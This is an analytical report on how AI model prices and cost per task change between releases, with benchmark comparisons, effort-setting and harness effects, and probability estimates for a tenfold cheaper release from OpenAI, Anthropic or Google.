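In two earlier releases, the cost of doing the same work changed less than the token price did. GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at twice its predecessor's token prices, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used about 40 percent fewer tokens, so running the Intelligence Index cost only about 20 percent more. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at half the token price. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put the saving per task at only 26 percent, which means that Opus 5 used about one and a half times as many tokens or a more expensive mix of them.

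| Newer model, compared with | Test | Price per token | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 | Intelligence Index | 2 times higher | 1.2 times higher |
| Opus 5, with Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | 2 times lower | 1.35 times lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index | 2.5 times higher | 1.75 times higher |
| GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | 2.5 times higher | About the same |

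In all four rows, the cost per task changed less than the price per token did. That may be partly deliberate. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task determines a model's real price. If so, a developer whose model needs few tokens can charge more for each one, and part of Astra's price increase was a charge for its efficiency.

Astra replaced Sol as OpenAI's flagship, so its results are relevant if the question is about flagship models. Its cost per task stayed level on one index and rose on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra came closer to a tenfold fall in November, with a threefold fall on Agents' Last Exam, but that figure is OpenAI's own and covers one test.

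### When most of the tokens come from the cache

A long coding session consists mostly of cached input, so the two prices that people usually quote, for fresh input and for output, can be a poor guide to the bill. Suppose that 97 percent of an agent's tokens are cached input, 2.5 percent are fresh input and 0.5 percent are output. A million tokens then cost

GPT-6 Astra: 0.97 × $1 + 0.025 × $10 + 0.005 × $50 = $1.47

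GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.97 × $0.10 + 0.025 × $2 + 0.005 × $10 = $0.20

Sol is about 7.5 times cheaper on this mix because its price for cached input is ten times lower, while its prices for fresh input and output are five times lower. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price for text that it writes to the cache. Applying that rate to all the fresh input reduces the ratio to 7.3.

These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis found that cost per task for the same pair fell at least 6.7-fold on coding and 4.5-fold on the general index. Those measurements don't depend on equal token use, and they support the same conclusion.

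For the same mix of tokens, Anthropic's 75 percent cut in the cached input price, with Fable 5.1, lowered the cost of using the model by about 50 percent, less than Woolf's estimate of 70 to 75 percent. Fable 5 had the same three prices as Astra, so a million tokens cost $1.47. With cached input at 25 cents instead of $1, they cost 74 cents.

Woolf's estimate is too high for this mix because cached tokens are so cheap. They make up 97 percent of the tokens but only 66 percent of the spending, so a 75 percent saving on them cuts total spending by about 50 percent. To save 70 percent overall, cached input would have to account for at least 93 percent of the spending, or about 99.6 percent of the tokens if the ratio of fresh input to output stayed the same.

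| Cached / fresh / output tokens | Astra or Fable 5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sol cheaper than Astra by | Fable 5.1 | Saving over Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 75 / 25 percent | $20.00 | $4.00 | 5 times | $20.00 | None |
| 70 / 20 / 10 percent | $7.70 | $1.47 | 5.2 times | $7.18 | 7 percent |
| 97 / 2.5 / 0.5 percent | $1.47 | $0.20 | 7.5 times | $0.74 | 49 percent |
| 99.6 / 0.33 / 0.07 percent | $1.06 | $0.11 | 9.4 times | $0.32 | 70 percent |

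Woolf writes that cached reads are 96 to 99 percent of "total token expenditure" for coding agents. The estimate follows only if "expenditure" means money, but it seems more likely to mean the number of tokens. Anthropic's own estimate of up to 45 percent for agents is close to the third row.

A lower cached price also doesn't reduce the number of tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis reported that the cut only partly offset Fable 5.1's higher token use on the Intelligence Index. The average task on that index therefore cost more with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, even though the cached price had fallen by three quarters and the other prices hadn't changed.

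### Better on which test?

Astra's lead over Sol on the Intelligence Index grew from zero to 6 points in September, though neither model changed. They tied on September 3. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index on which Astra led by 4 points. After another revision that month, Astra scored 53 and Sol scored 47.

The revisions replaced easier tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science exam, because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. It added AA-Briefcase, which gives models multi-week office projects with thousands of files, and later added a harder version of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra scored 59 percent and Sol 40. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 to 45 percent of the index, to make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

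Even the original tie was an average of large gains and losses. On launch day, Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, and its hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51 percent, compared with Sol's 92 percent. But it scored about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA, which rates professional work across 44 occupations on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Customers could reasonably have disagreed about whether OpenAI's new flagship was better than the old one.

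GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate current models well, a problem known as saturation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores between 92 and 94.6 percent for all nine models it lists, from three companies. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6, so Luna looks nearly as good as Sol at a fifth of the launch price. But Luna scored 58.5 percent to Sol's 83 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and 41 percent to Sol's 91.5 on finding details in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

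A saturated test makes the price of a given capability appear to fall faster than it does, because any competent small model can pass. The yearly price trends call for some care because several rely heavily on GPQA Diamond. Most of their thresholds were well below the test's ceiling when the data were collected, but a forecaster who extends those trends to the best models of late 2026 needs a harder test.

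### Luna against Fable 5

When OpenAI cut Luna's price to a fifth in July, it said the model outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost per task nearly 99 percent lower. At Luna's launch, OpenAI had put its cost on that test at around one-sixteenth of Fable 5's. The price cut brings that down to about one-eightieth, or 98.75 percent lower.

Since the two models come from different companies, the claim doesn't count under any of the three readings. It still helps show how a huge ratio arises, because OpenAI and Artificial Analysis published results for both models on other tests.

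| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Coding Agent Index | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| Intelligence Index, July version | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Intelligence Index, September version | 38 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.7 | 80 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo) | 1,592 | 1,760 |

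Luna is clearly ahead on one test, about level on another and behind on the rest. It trails by 168 points on GDPval-AA, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer its work about 28 percent of the time.

Luna's cost advantage, by contrast, is large both on average and on coding. In July, *Frontier AI Just Got Better and Cheaper* listed Artificial Analysis' average cost per task as $2.75 for Fable 5 and 21 cents for Luna, a 13-fold difference. With the later price cut, the difference would be about 65-fold for the same number of tokens. On coding, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that Sol cost about 40 percent less per task than Fable 5 and that Luna cost about 80 percent less than Sol. Luna was therefore about 8 times cheaper than Fable 5 on coding before the cut and would be about 40 times cheaper after it.

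A small model is dozens of times cheaper than a rival's flagship on almost any test, but it is "dozens of times cheaper and better" only on a test where it happens to score higher. With a difference of a few points, a company could announce a huge gain or have only a cheap model that isn't as good. OpenAI published results on nearly 40 tests with GPT-5.6, and a company with that many to choose from can usually find one where the small model wins.

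Luna's win on Agents' Last Exam may also be smaller than it looks, because Fable 5's safeguards complicate its scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when the safeguards flagged a request through the API, Fable 5 refused to answer, and the tester could either retry the request on the older Opus 4.8 or count a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index. If something similar happened on Agents' Last Exam, part of Luna's lead comes from requests that Fable 5 refused. Customers would have had the same trouble only if they had the same kind of work.

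The scores may also include partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both the share of tasks a model fully completed and an average score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3 percent of the tasks in that version and had an average score of 48.4. OpenAI's figure for Sol, 52.7, is much closer to that average than to the completion rate. If Luna's 50.3 is also an average that includes partial credit, Luna probably completed far fewer than half the tasks.

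Finally, OpenAI's costs are estimates simulated from how its models behave in production, and the company warned that real results could vary substantially. That uncertainty wouldn't erase an 80-fold gap, but it could easily matter for a gap close to tenfold.

The comparison between Luna and OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Luna led on Agents' Last Exam, 50.3 to 46.9, and trailed on the Intelligence Index, 51.2 to 54.8. Price aside, whether Luna was better than GPT-5.5 therefore depended on the test.

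### Effort settings

Changing a model's settings can change its cost as much as switching to another model. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, Luna cost about 1 cent per task at low effort. It cost 18 cents at maximum effort, on a slightly earlier version of the same index. Its headline score comes from the more expensive settings. With reasoning turned off, Luna completed only 5.7 percent of the tasks in Snorkel AI's table.

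Quoting a model's score at maximum effort beside its cost at low effort is misleading, because no single setting offers both. Running the old model at maximum effort can also mislead, by exaggerating the saving from switching to the new one. In April, GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for a quarter of the cost, about $1,200 instead of $4,800 for the whole Intelligence Index. If Opus 4.7 would have scored almost as well at a lower setting, its customers could have had part of that saving without changing models. The fair baseline is the cheapest setting at which the old model reaches the score being compared.

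GPT-5.6 Terra launched at half of Sol's price per token, but Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that some effort setting of Sol or Luna always scored higher for no more money or matched Terra's score for less. A customer trying to save money on Sol would have done better to lower its effort setting or switch to Luna than to move to Terra.

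### The cool reception of GPT-6 Sol

GPT-6 Sol was cheaper and better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests. But Woolf, who uses these models for programming, called GPT-6 Sol a "dud" in performance.

One programmer's opinion is weak evidence, but it fits the one-point gain that Artificial Analysis' figures imply. Woolf also found the replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, comparable to Astra, which matches the independent scores. OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-6 Sol would therefore have misled a forecaster who settled the question on launch day.

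### The same model in different software

A model that works in many steps needs a harness, the program that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness.

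OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that kept the reasoning and another that replaced old history with a summary. Sol then scored 38.3 percent and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

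The score nearly tripled with a sixth of the output, while the model and its price stayed the same. If OpenAI had changed the harness in the same week as it released a new model, and compared the new model in the new harness with the old model in the old one, this gain would have seemed to come entirely from the new model.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while a second harness uses the developer's own memory features. These are some of the results on games that are not public:

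| Effort | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent for $26,098 | 98.6 percent for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8 percent for $40,705 | 99.9 percent for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 percent for $48,090 | 98.4 percent for $19,285 |
| No reasoning | 35.2 percent for $49,791 | 96.7 percent for $23,457 |

At high effort, the better harness cut the cost by more than half and nearly doubled the score. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both columns, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it. More reasoning can therefore save money on long tasks, although it usually adds to the cost of a single answer.

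The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that its own settings are closer to what customers use, which is a fair point for customers who use OpenAI's products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the view that such settings are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." ARC Prize now publishes both sets of results with labels.

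For a forecast about a release, the old and new models should each run in the best harness available on the day of the comparison. Otherwise, a harness improvement that also helps the old model is credited to the new one.

### A standard for a fair claim

A fair claim that a new model is tenfold cheaper and better should rest on several tests chosen before the results are known. The tests should cover different kinds of work, be hard enough that the old model scores well below the maximum, and include some private questions. The new model doesn't have to score higher on every test, since hardly any model does, but it shouldn't do much worse on the work that customers bought the old one for. Luna doesn't meet this standard against Fable 5 because of its results on software and professional work.

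The claim should also include the effort setting and harness for both models, with each model's score and cost taken from the same run. The old model should be run at its cheapest setting that reaches the score.

Cost should be measured as the price per successful task, as in the cost-of-pass measure, which divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. *Frontier AI Just Got Better and Cheaper* points out that Artificial Analysis' cost per task doesn't measure this, because it averages spending over every task a model tries, including those it fails. Success also needs a strict definition. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, Astra scored 68.5 percent with partial credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6 percent of the workflows.

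Suppose an old model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a new one costs 20 cents and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Each success then costs $2.50 with the old model and 33 cents with the new one, so the tenfold saving per attempt is a 7.5-fold saving per success. The new model also fails more often, so it isn't obviously better.

Somebody may also have to check the work, a cost that OpenAI's Sarah Friar counts too. With a cost of checking for each attempt, the formula becomes

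cost per success = (price per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

If checking takes $3 of a person's time, each success costs $6.25 with the old model and $5.33 with the new one, a ratio of only 1.2. Even if the new model matched the old one's 80 percent success rate, the ratio would be just 1.6, because the person's time makes up most of the cost.

A company deciding whether to switch models should include checking costs, but a forecast of a developer's prices should use the price per successful task without them. Because of checking costs, a customer could get a real tenfold price cut and hardly notice it in the total cost of the work.

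## Putting a probability on it

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a tenfold release from the price trend or from the record of past releases. The trend rests on more data but describes the whole market. The record covers individual developers, but it is short and includes some cases because they attracted attention. Using both is worthwhile because they have different sources of error.

### The trend with a spread

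Price falls multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. On a base-10 scale, a tenfold fall is 1, a twofold fall is about 0.3 and no change is 0. If prices fall by a factor of r a year, the expected fall over m months is

centre = (m ÷ 12) × log₁₀(r)

If prices fall 10-fold a year, the expected fall on a log10 scale is 0.5 over six months and 0.25 over three. The simplest assumption is that actual falls follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around these values, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over six months and 0.3 over three. About two thirds of six-month falls would then be between 1.4-fold and 7-fold, and about two thirds of three-month changes would be between a 12 percent price rise and a 3.5-fold fall.

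The chance of a fall of tenfold or more is

1 − Φ((1 − centre) ÷ spread)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Over six months, a tenfold fall is 1.43 standard deviations above the centre, and about 8 percent of the curve lies beyond that point. Over three months it is 2.5 standard deviations above, which leaves 0.6 percent.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Chance in 3 months | Chance in 6 months |
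|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 0.6 percent | 8 percent |
| 13 times | Roodman and Bye, average | 0.8 percent | 10 percent |
| 31 times | Gundlach and colleagues, top science band | 2 percent | 23 percent |
| 75 times | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 4 percent | 43 percent |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the fixed-capability reading if the old model is a recent flagship. They show how much the six-month forecast depends on the choice of rate. The forecast also depends on the spread, which is a guess. At a tenfold annual rate over six months, a spread of 0.25 gives a probability of 2 percent, and a spread of 0.5 gives 16 percent.

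### Why the bell curve understates jumps

Prices hardly move for months and then drop when a new model appears, so they don't fit a bell curve, which assumes that a large fall is the sum of many small ones. Zhu found that two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of the total fall in the quality-adjusted price between January 2025 and July 2026. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in those two months. GPT-5 nano, a small new model, accounted for about 43 percent of September's fall. The quality-adjusted price didn't fall between January and July 2026.

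Competition can also produce jumps. Gundlach and colleagues suspect it caused a sudden price drop among models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, because open-weight models showed no such drop.

Suppose we add jumps to the three-month forecast, so that nine cycles in ten are ordinary, with a centre of 0.18, and in the tenth a small model catches up with a large one, with a centre of 0.9. If both kinds of cycle have a spread of 0.21, the overall average and spread are still 0.25 and 0.3, but the chance of a tenfold fall rises from 0.6 percent to about 3 percent. Over six months, a similar change (with jumps in one cycle out of five) raises the chance only from 8 to 9 percent, because a tenfold fall was already much closer to the centre.

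The record of direct successors shows the same problem. Across the 15 successions since GPT-5, the average fall from launch price was 0.12 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the assumed three-month spread is reasonable. Under a bell curve with those values, a tenfold fall would happen about once in 250 releases, but it happened once in these 15, with GPT-6 Luna. That fall is tenfold only when measured from its predecessor's launch price, which was short-lived.

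CatalystNeuro describes an even larger price drop. The cost per task of reaching one level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. With a trend of 10 times a year and a spread of 0.35, a bell curve predicts a drop that large about once in 5,000 tries. CatalystNeuro may have picked a level whose price fell unusually far, but the bell curve can't be right if such cases are easy to find.

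### The record of releases

For the fixed-capability reading, the record can be turned into a rate per month. If successes arrive at random at a rate of λ a month, the chance of at least one in m months is

1 − e^(−λm)

OpenAI made eight of the ten releases that matched an older model on at least one test at a tenth of the price. Those eight came in the 45 months from March 2023 to November 2026, a rate that implies a 41 percent chance of another from OpenAI within three months and 66 percent within six. Only one of the eight came in the last 15 months, and that slower rate implies 18 percent and 33 percent. Anthropic and Google have each made one such release since early 2024, which implies about a 9 percent chance for each company within three months and 17 percent within six.

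Those figures use a lenient standard, under which one favorable test is enough. At most four of the ten new models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3 and GPT-5) could count as general replacements. With the three developers pooled, those four give a chance of about 10 percent in three months and 19 percent in six. None of the four came out after August 2025, so the count for the last 15 months is zero. Statisticians often add half a success to a count of zero, because it doesn't mean that the chance is zero. With that adjustment, the last 15 months give about 3 percent in three months and 6 percent in six.

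When each model is compared with its direct successor in the same tier, two or three of 23 successors were ten times cheaper, including zero or one of the last 15. Adding half a success and half a failure to the count for the last 15 gives an estimated probability of 3 to 9 percent per succession.

That record leaves out Claude Haiku because its cycle lasted about a year. But a prediction in August 2026 that the next Haiku would be ten times cheaper would have come true within three months, at least for short prompts. For prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, Willison lists the new model at 50 cents and $2.50, half the old price. A forecast that starts today covers the rest of the current cycle, so a model that has gone a long time without a replacement should get a higher probability.

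The probability also depends on whether the forecast names a particular model. If each of a developer's four tiers had an independent 3 percent chance of a tenfold price cut, the chance of at least one such cut would be about 11 percent. The true figure would be lower, because tiers share software and chips and their prices tend to move together. Still, a forecast that some OpenAI model will be ten times cheaper than its predecessor is much more likely to be right than one that specifies the next Sol.

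### Estimates for each reading

These are this report's own estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from December 2026. The baseline is the old model's standard price at the start of the period.

| Reading | Within 3 months | Within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-capability, any one published test | 10 to 35 percent | 20 to 55 percent |
| Fixed-capability, several tests chosen beforehand | 3 to 8 percent | 8 to 20 percent |
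| Same-tier, for one named tier | About 1 percent | 2 to 4 percent |
| Flagship | Under 1 percent | About 1 percent |

The first row comes from the record alone, and OpenAI belongs near the top of each range.

The second row combines both methods. For recently reached capabilities, the trend gives a 2 to 4 percent chance within three months and 23 to 43 percent within six, counting cheaper models from any company. If one large developer supplies the cheaper model about half the time, its chances are half as large. Allowing for jumps then raises the three-month figure several times over. The record of general replacements gives 3 to 10 percent for three months and 6 to 19 percent for six, so the two methods roughly agree.

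The fitted bell curve and the recent record agree less well on the same-tier reading, where the curve gives 0.4 percent per succession and the record gives 3 to 9 percent. The estimate is closer to the curve's figure because past successes depended on overpriced predecessors and easy early savings, which are mostly gone now. Haiku and Luna have both just become much cheaper, and another tenfold cut would bring their price to one cent per million input tokens.

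The flagship estimate is lower still, because computing is scarce and developers usually spend efficiency gains at the top on a better model.

### What should change these estimates

The probability depends most on whether the current model is overpriced for its quality. If a developer launched another model as expensive for its quality as GPT-4.5, the chance that its replacement would be ten times cheaper would be far above 1 percent. A high price alone isn't enough to raise the chance that much. OpenAI's "pro" models, which use more computing per answer, have cost 10 to 12 times as much as the standard versions for several generations, and GPT-5.2 pro cost more than GPT-5 pro.

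Cost per task can reveal that a model is overpriced when its list price does not. In October, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Willison collected, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. Running the whole index cost $13,129 with Fable and $2,407 with Argon. Argon's price has since doubled, but Anthropic could still make that score more than 2.5 times cheaper just by matching Google's cost.

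The probability is also higher when a developer's current model family lacks a small model, and Google is the clearest case. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its family, costs 15 times as much as Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. If Google released a small Gemini 4 model at the same price as those two, it would only have to match Hydrogen's capability to meet the fixed-capability reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 25 cents and $1.50, partly fills the gap but belongs to an earlier generation.

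Cheap rivals push AI companies to cut prices and improve quality. In November, Meta launched Muse Ember at the same short-prompt prices as GPT-6 Luna. In the chart that Willison reproduced, Ember scored about 36 on the Intelligence Index at 14 cents a task, while Luna scored about 23.5 at 10 cents. OpenAI could respond with a better Luna at the same price, which would make a tenfold price drop more likely under the fixed-capability reading but not under the same-tier reading. Among more capable models, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at $2 and $10, two points above GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of its price.

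The adjustment for new chips is smaller. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, which is an improvement of only about 1.5 times a year. If new chips cut a developer's average cost by an extra factor of 1.3 over six months, and the developer passes on the saving, that adds 0.11 to the centre of the forecast and raises the 8 percent probability from the basic example to between 13 and 14 percent.

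A shortage of computing power should lower the estimate, especially for flagship models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But competition can outweigh a shortage. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of capacity, but it repeatedly delayed the change and in July kept the model on its more expensive plans. Willison credits this mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's token prices stayed at $10 and $50, so customers got better access but not a price cut.

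### How past price forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Altman forecast that GPT-5.2's level of capability could be about 100 times cheaper by the end of 2027. That forecast is on course so far. By early December, 44% of the time had passed, so at a steady pace that capability should have become about eight times cheaper.

GPT-5.2 launched at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, an average of $4.81 with three input tokens for each output token. Since its price cut in July, GPT-5.6 Luna costs 45 cents on the same mix, or 10.7 times less. OpenAI reports that Luna scores 92.3 percent on GPQA Diamond and 62.7 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4 and 55.6 percent at its launch, though GPQA Diamond is too easy to distinguish the two models. Luna also matched the later GPT-5.4 on the benchmark that Tom's Hardware cited, so it is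 a fair substitute for GPT-5.2 on several tests.

Muse Ember and Haiku 5.5 are cheaper still, at 20 cents on that mix, 24 times less than GPT-5.2. They may be good enough too, since Ember's index score is close to the 38 that GPT-5.6 Luna had in September. For Altman's forecast to come true, prices would have to fall a further 9.4-fold from Luna's level, or 4.2-fold from Ember's, in under 13 months. The usual fall of about tenfold a year would be enough for either. However, Altman was talking about the cost of running a model, and part of Luna's price cut probably came from a lower profit margin.

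Dichter projects a faster decline, with a given capability becoming 100 times cheaper in about a year at the pace CatalystNeuro measured in August 2026. It is too early to judge that projection. Zhu warns against this kind of extrapolation, because starting the measurement just one month later lowers the estimated yearly decline from about 40 percent to 35 percent.

Forecasting platforms have asked few questions about model prices. In June 2023, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023) asked whether the input price would fall by at least two thirds, to $10 per million tokens, before 2024. Its 31 forecasters gave this a 43 percent chance. It resolved yes when GPT-4 Turbo came out on November 6 at exactly $10. Assuming a tenfold price drop per year, with a spread of 0.35, would have given a somewhat better forecast of about 60 percent. But the output price only halved,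 so the average price fell 2.5-fold, and the same question about the average would have resolved no.

Traders made the opposite mistake about a flagship model, expecting too low a price. In late 2024, *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold about OpenAI's next generation of model, at one point showed a 58 percent chance of a price under $30 and only a 13 percent chance of $100 to $300. GPT-4.5 launched in February 2025 at $75 for input and $150 for output, and the market resolved to $100 to $300. Its formula weighted input to output two to one, which gives an average of exactly $100. A three-to-one weighting would have given $93.75, in the bracket below.

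On these two questions, forecasters underestimated how far the price of existing capability would fall and overestimated the drop for the next flagship, which fits the rest of the evidence. But two questions can't establish a pattern, and both results depended on details of the wording.

An open contract shows how such a question can lead to a dispute. Solflare's *How low will the OpenAI GPT 5.5 input token price get* offers bets on whether the price will reach $4, $3, $2 or $1 in 2026. Under its rules, promotional prices don't count, and if OpenAI replaces the model, "the closest equivalent product controls". The first three bets win if that product is GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2, but all four lose if it is GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8.

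### A question that could be settled

A good question has to close several other loopholes. A free model would satisfy any price ratio, and *Prices Tumble*, an account of the 2024 price war, lists two from the Chinese company Baidu and a free preview of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discounts can also be large enough to matter. Meta sells Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 and $4.25, but charges 10 and 20 cents to customers who let it use their data, which makes the same model 16 times cheaper on the usual mix.

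Tokenizer changes can also make comparisons of list prices misleading. Claude Sonnet 5's token price was a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's, but when Willison ran an English document through both tokenizers, the new one produced 1.42 times as many tokens, so the price of processing that document fell by only about 5 percent.

This question tests the fixed-capability reading over six months:

*Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will OpenAI release a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra at a tenth of the cost per task or less?*

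The answer is yes if a model meets all of these conditions:

- OpenAI first offers it to all paying API customers between those dates. Invitation-only previews and price cuts on existing models don't count.
- At a single effort setting, it at least equals GPT-6.2 Astra's best scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Coding Agent Index and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as run by Epoch AI. It may fall up to one point short on one of the three.
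- At that setting, its average cost per task on each Artificial Analysis index is no more than a tenth of Astra's. Astra's cost is that of the cheapest setting that earns its best score.
- All costs use standard list prices, without promotions, free previews or discounts for delayed work or shared data. Astra's prices stay fixed at $8 for input, 40 cents for cached input and $40 for output, even if OpenAI changes them.
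- Both models run on the same version of each test. The question is void if the testers haven't published the necessary scores and costs by August 31, 2027.

A reasonable forecast is about 12 percent. OpenAI already has a candidate tier in GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 and $5, an eighth of Astra's price. A new Terra that matched Astra would need only a small further saving, from a lower price or fewer tokens, to be ten times cheaper, but matching Astra on all three tests is harder.

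The forecast would drop to about 3 percent under the same-tier reading, which compares the next Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol. It would be about 1 percent under the flagship reading, which counts only the model that OpenAI recommends for the hardest projects.
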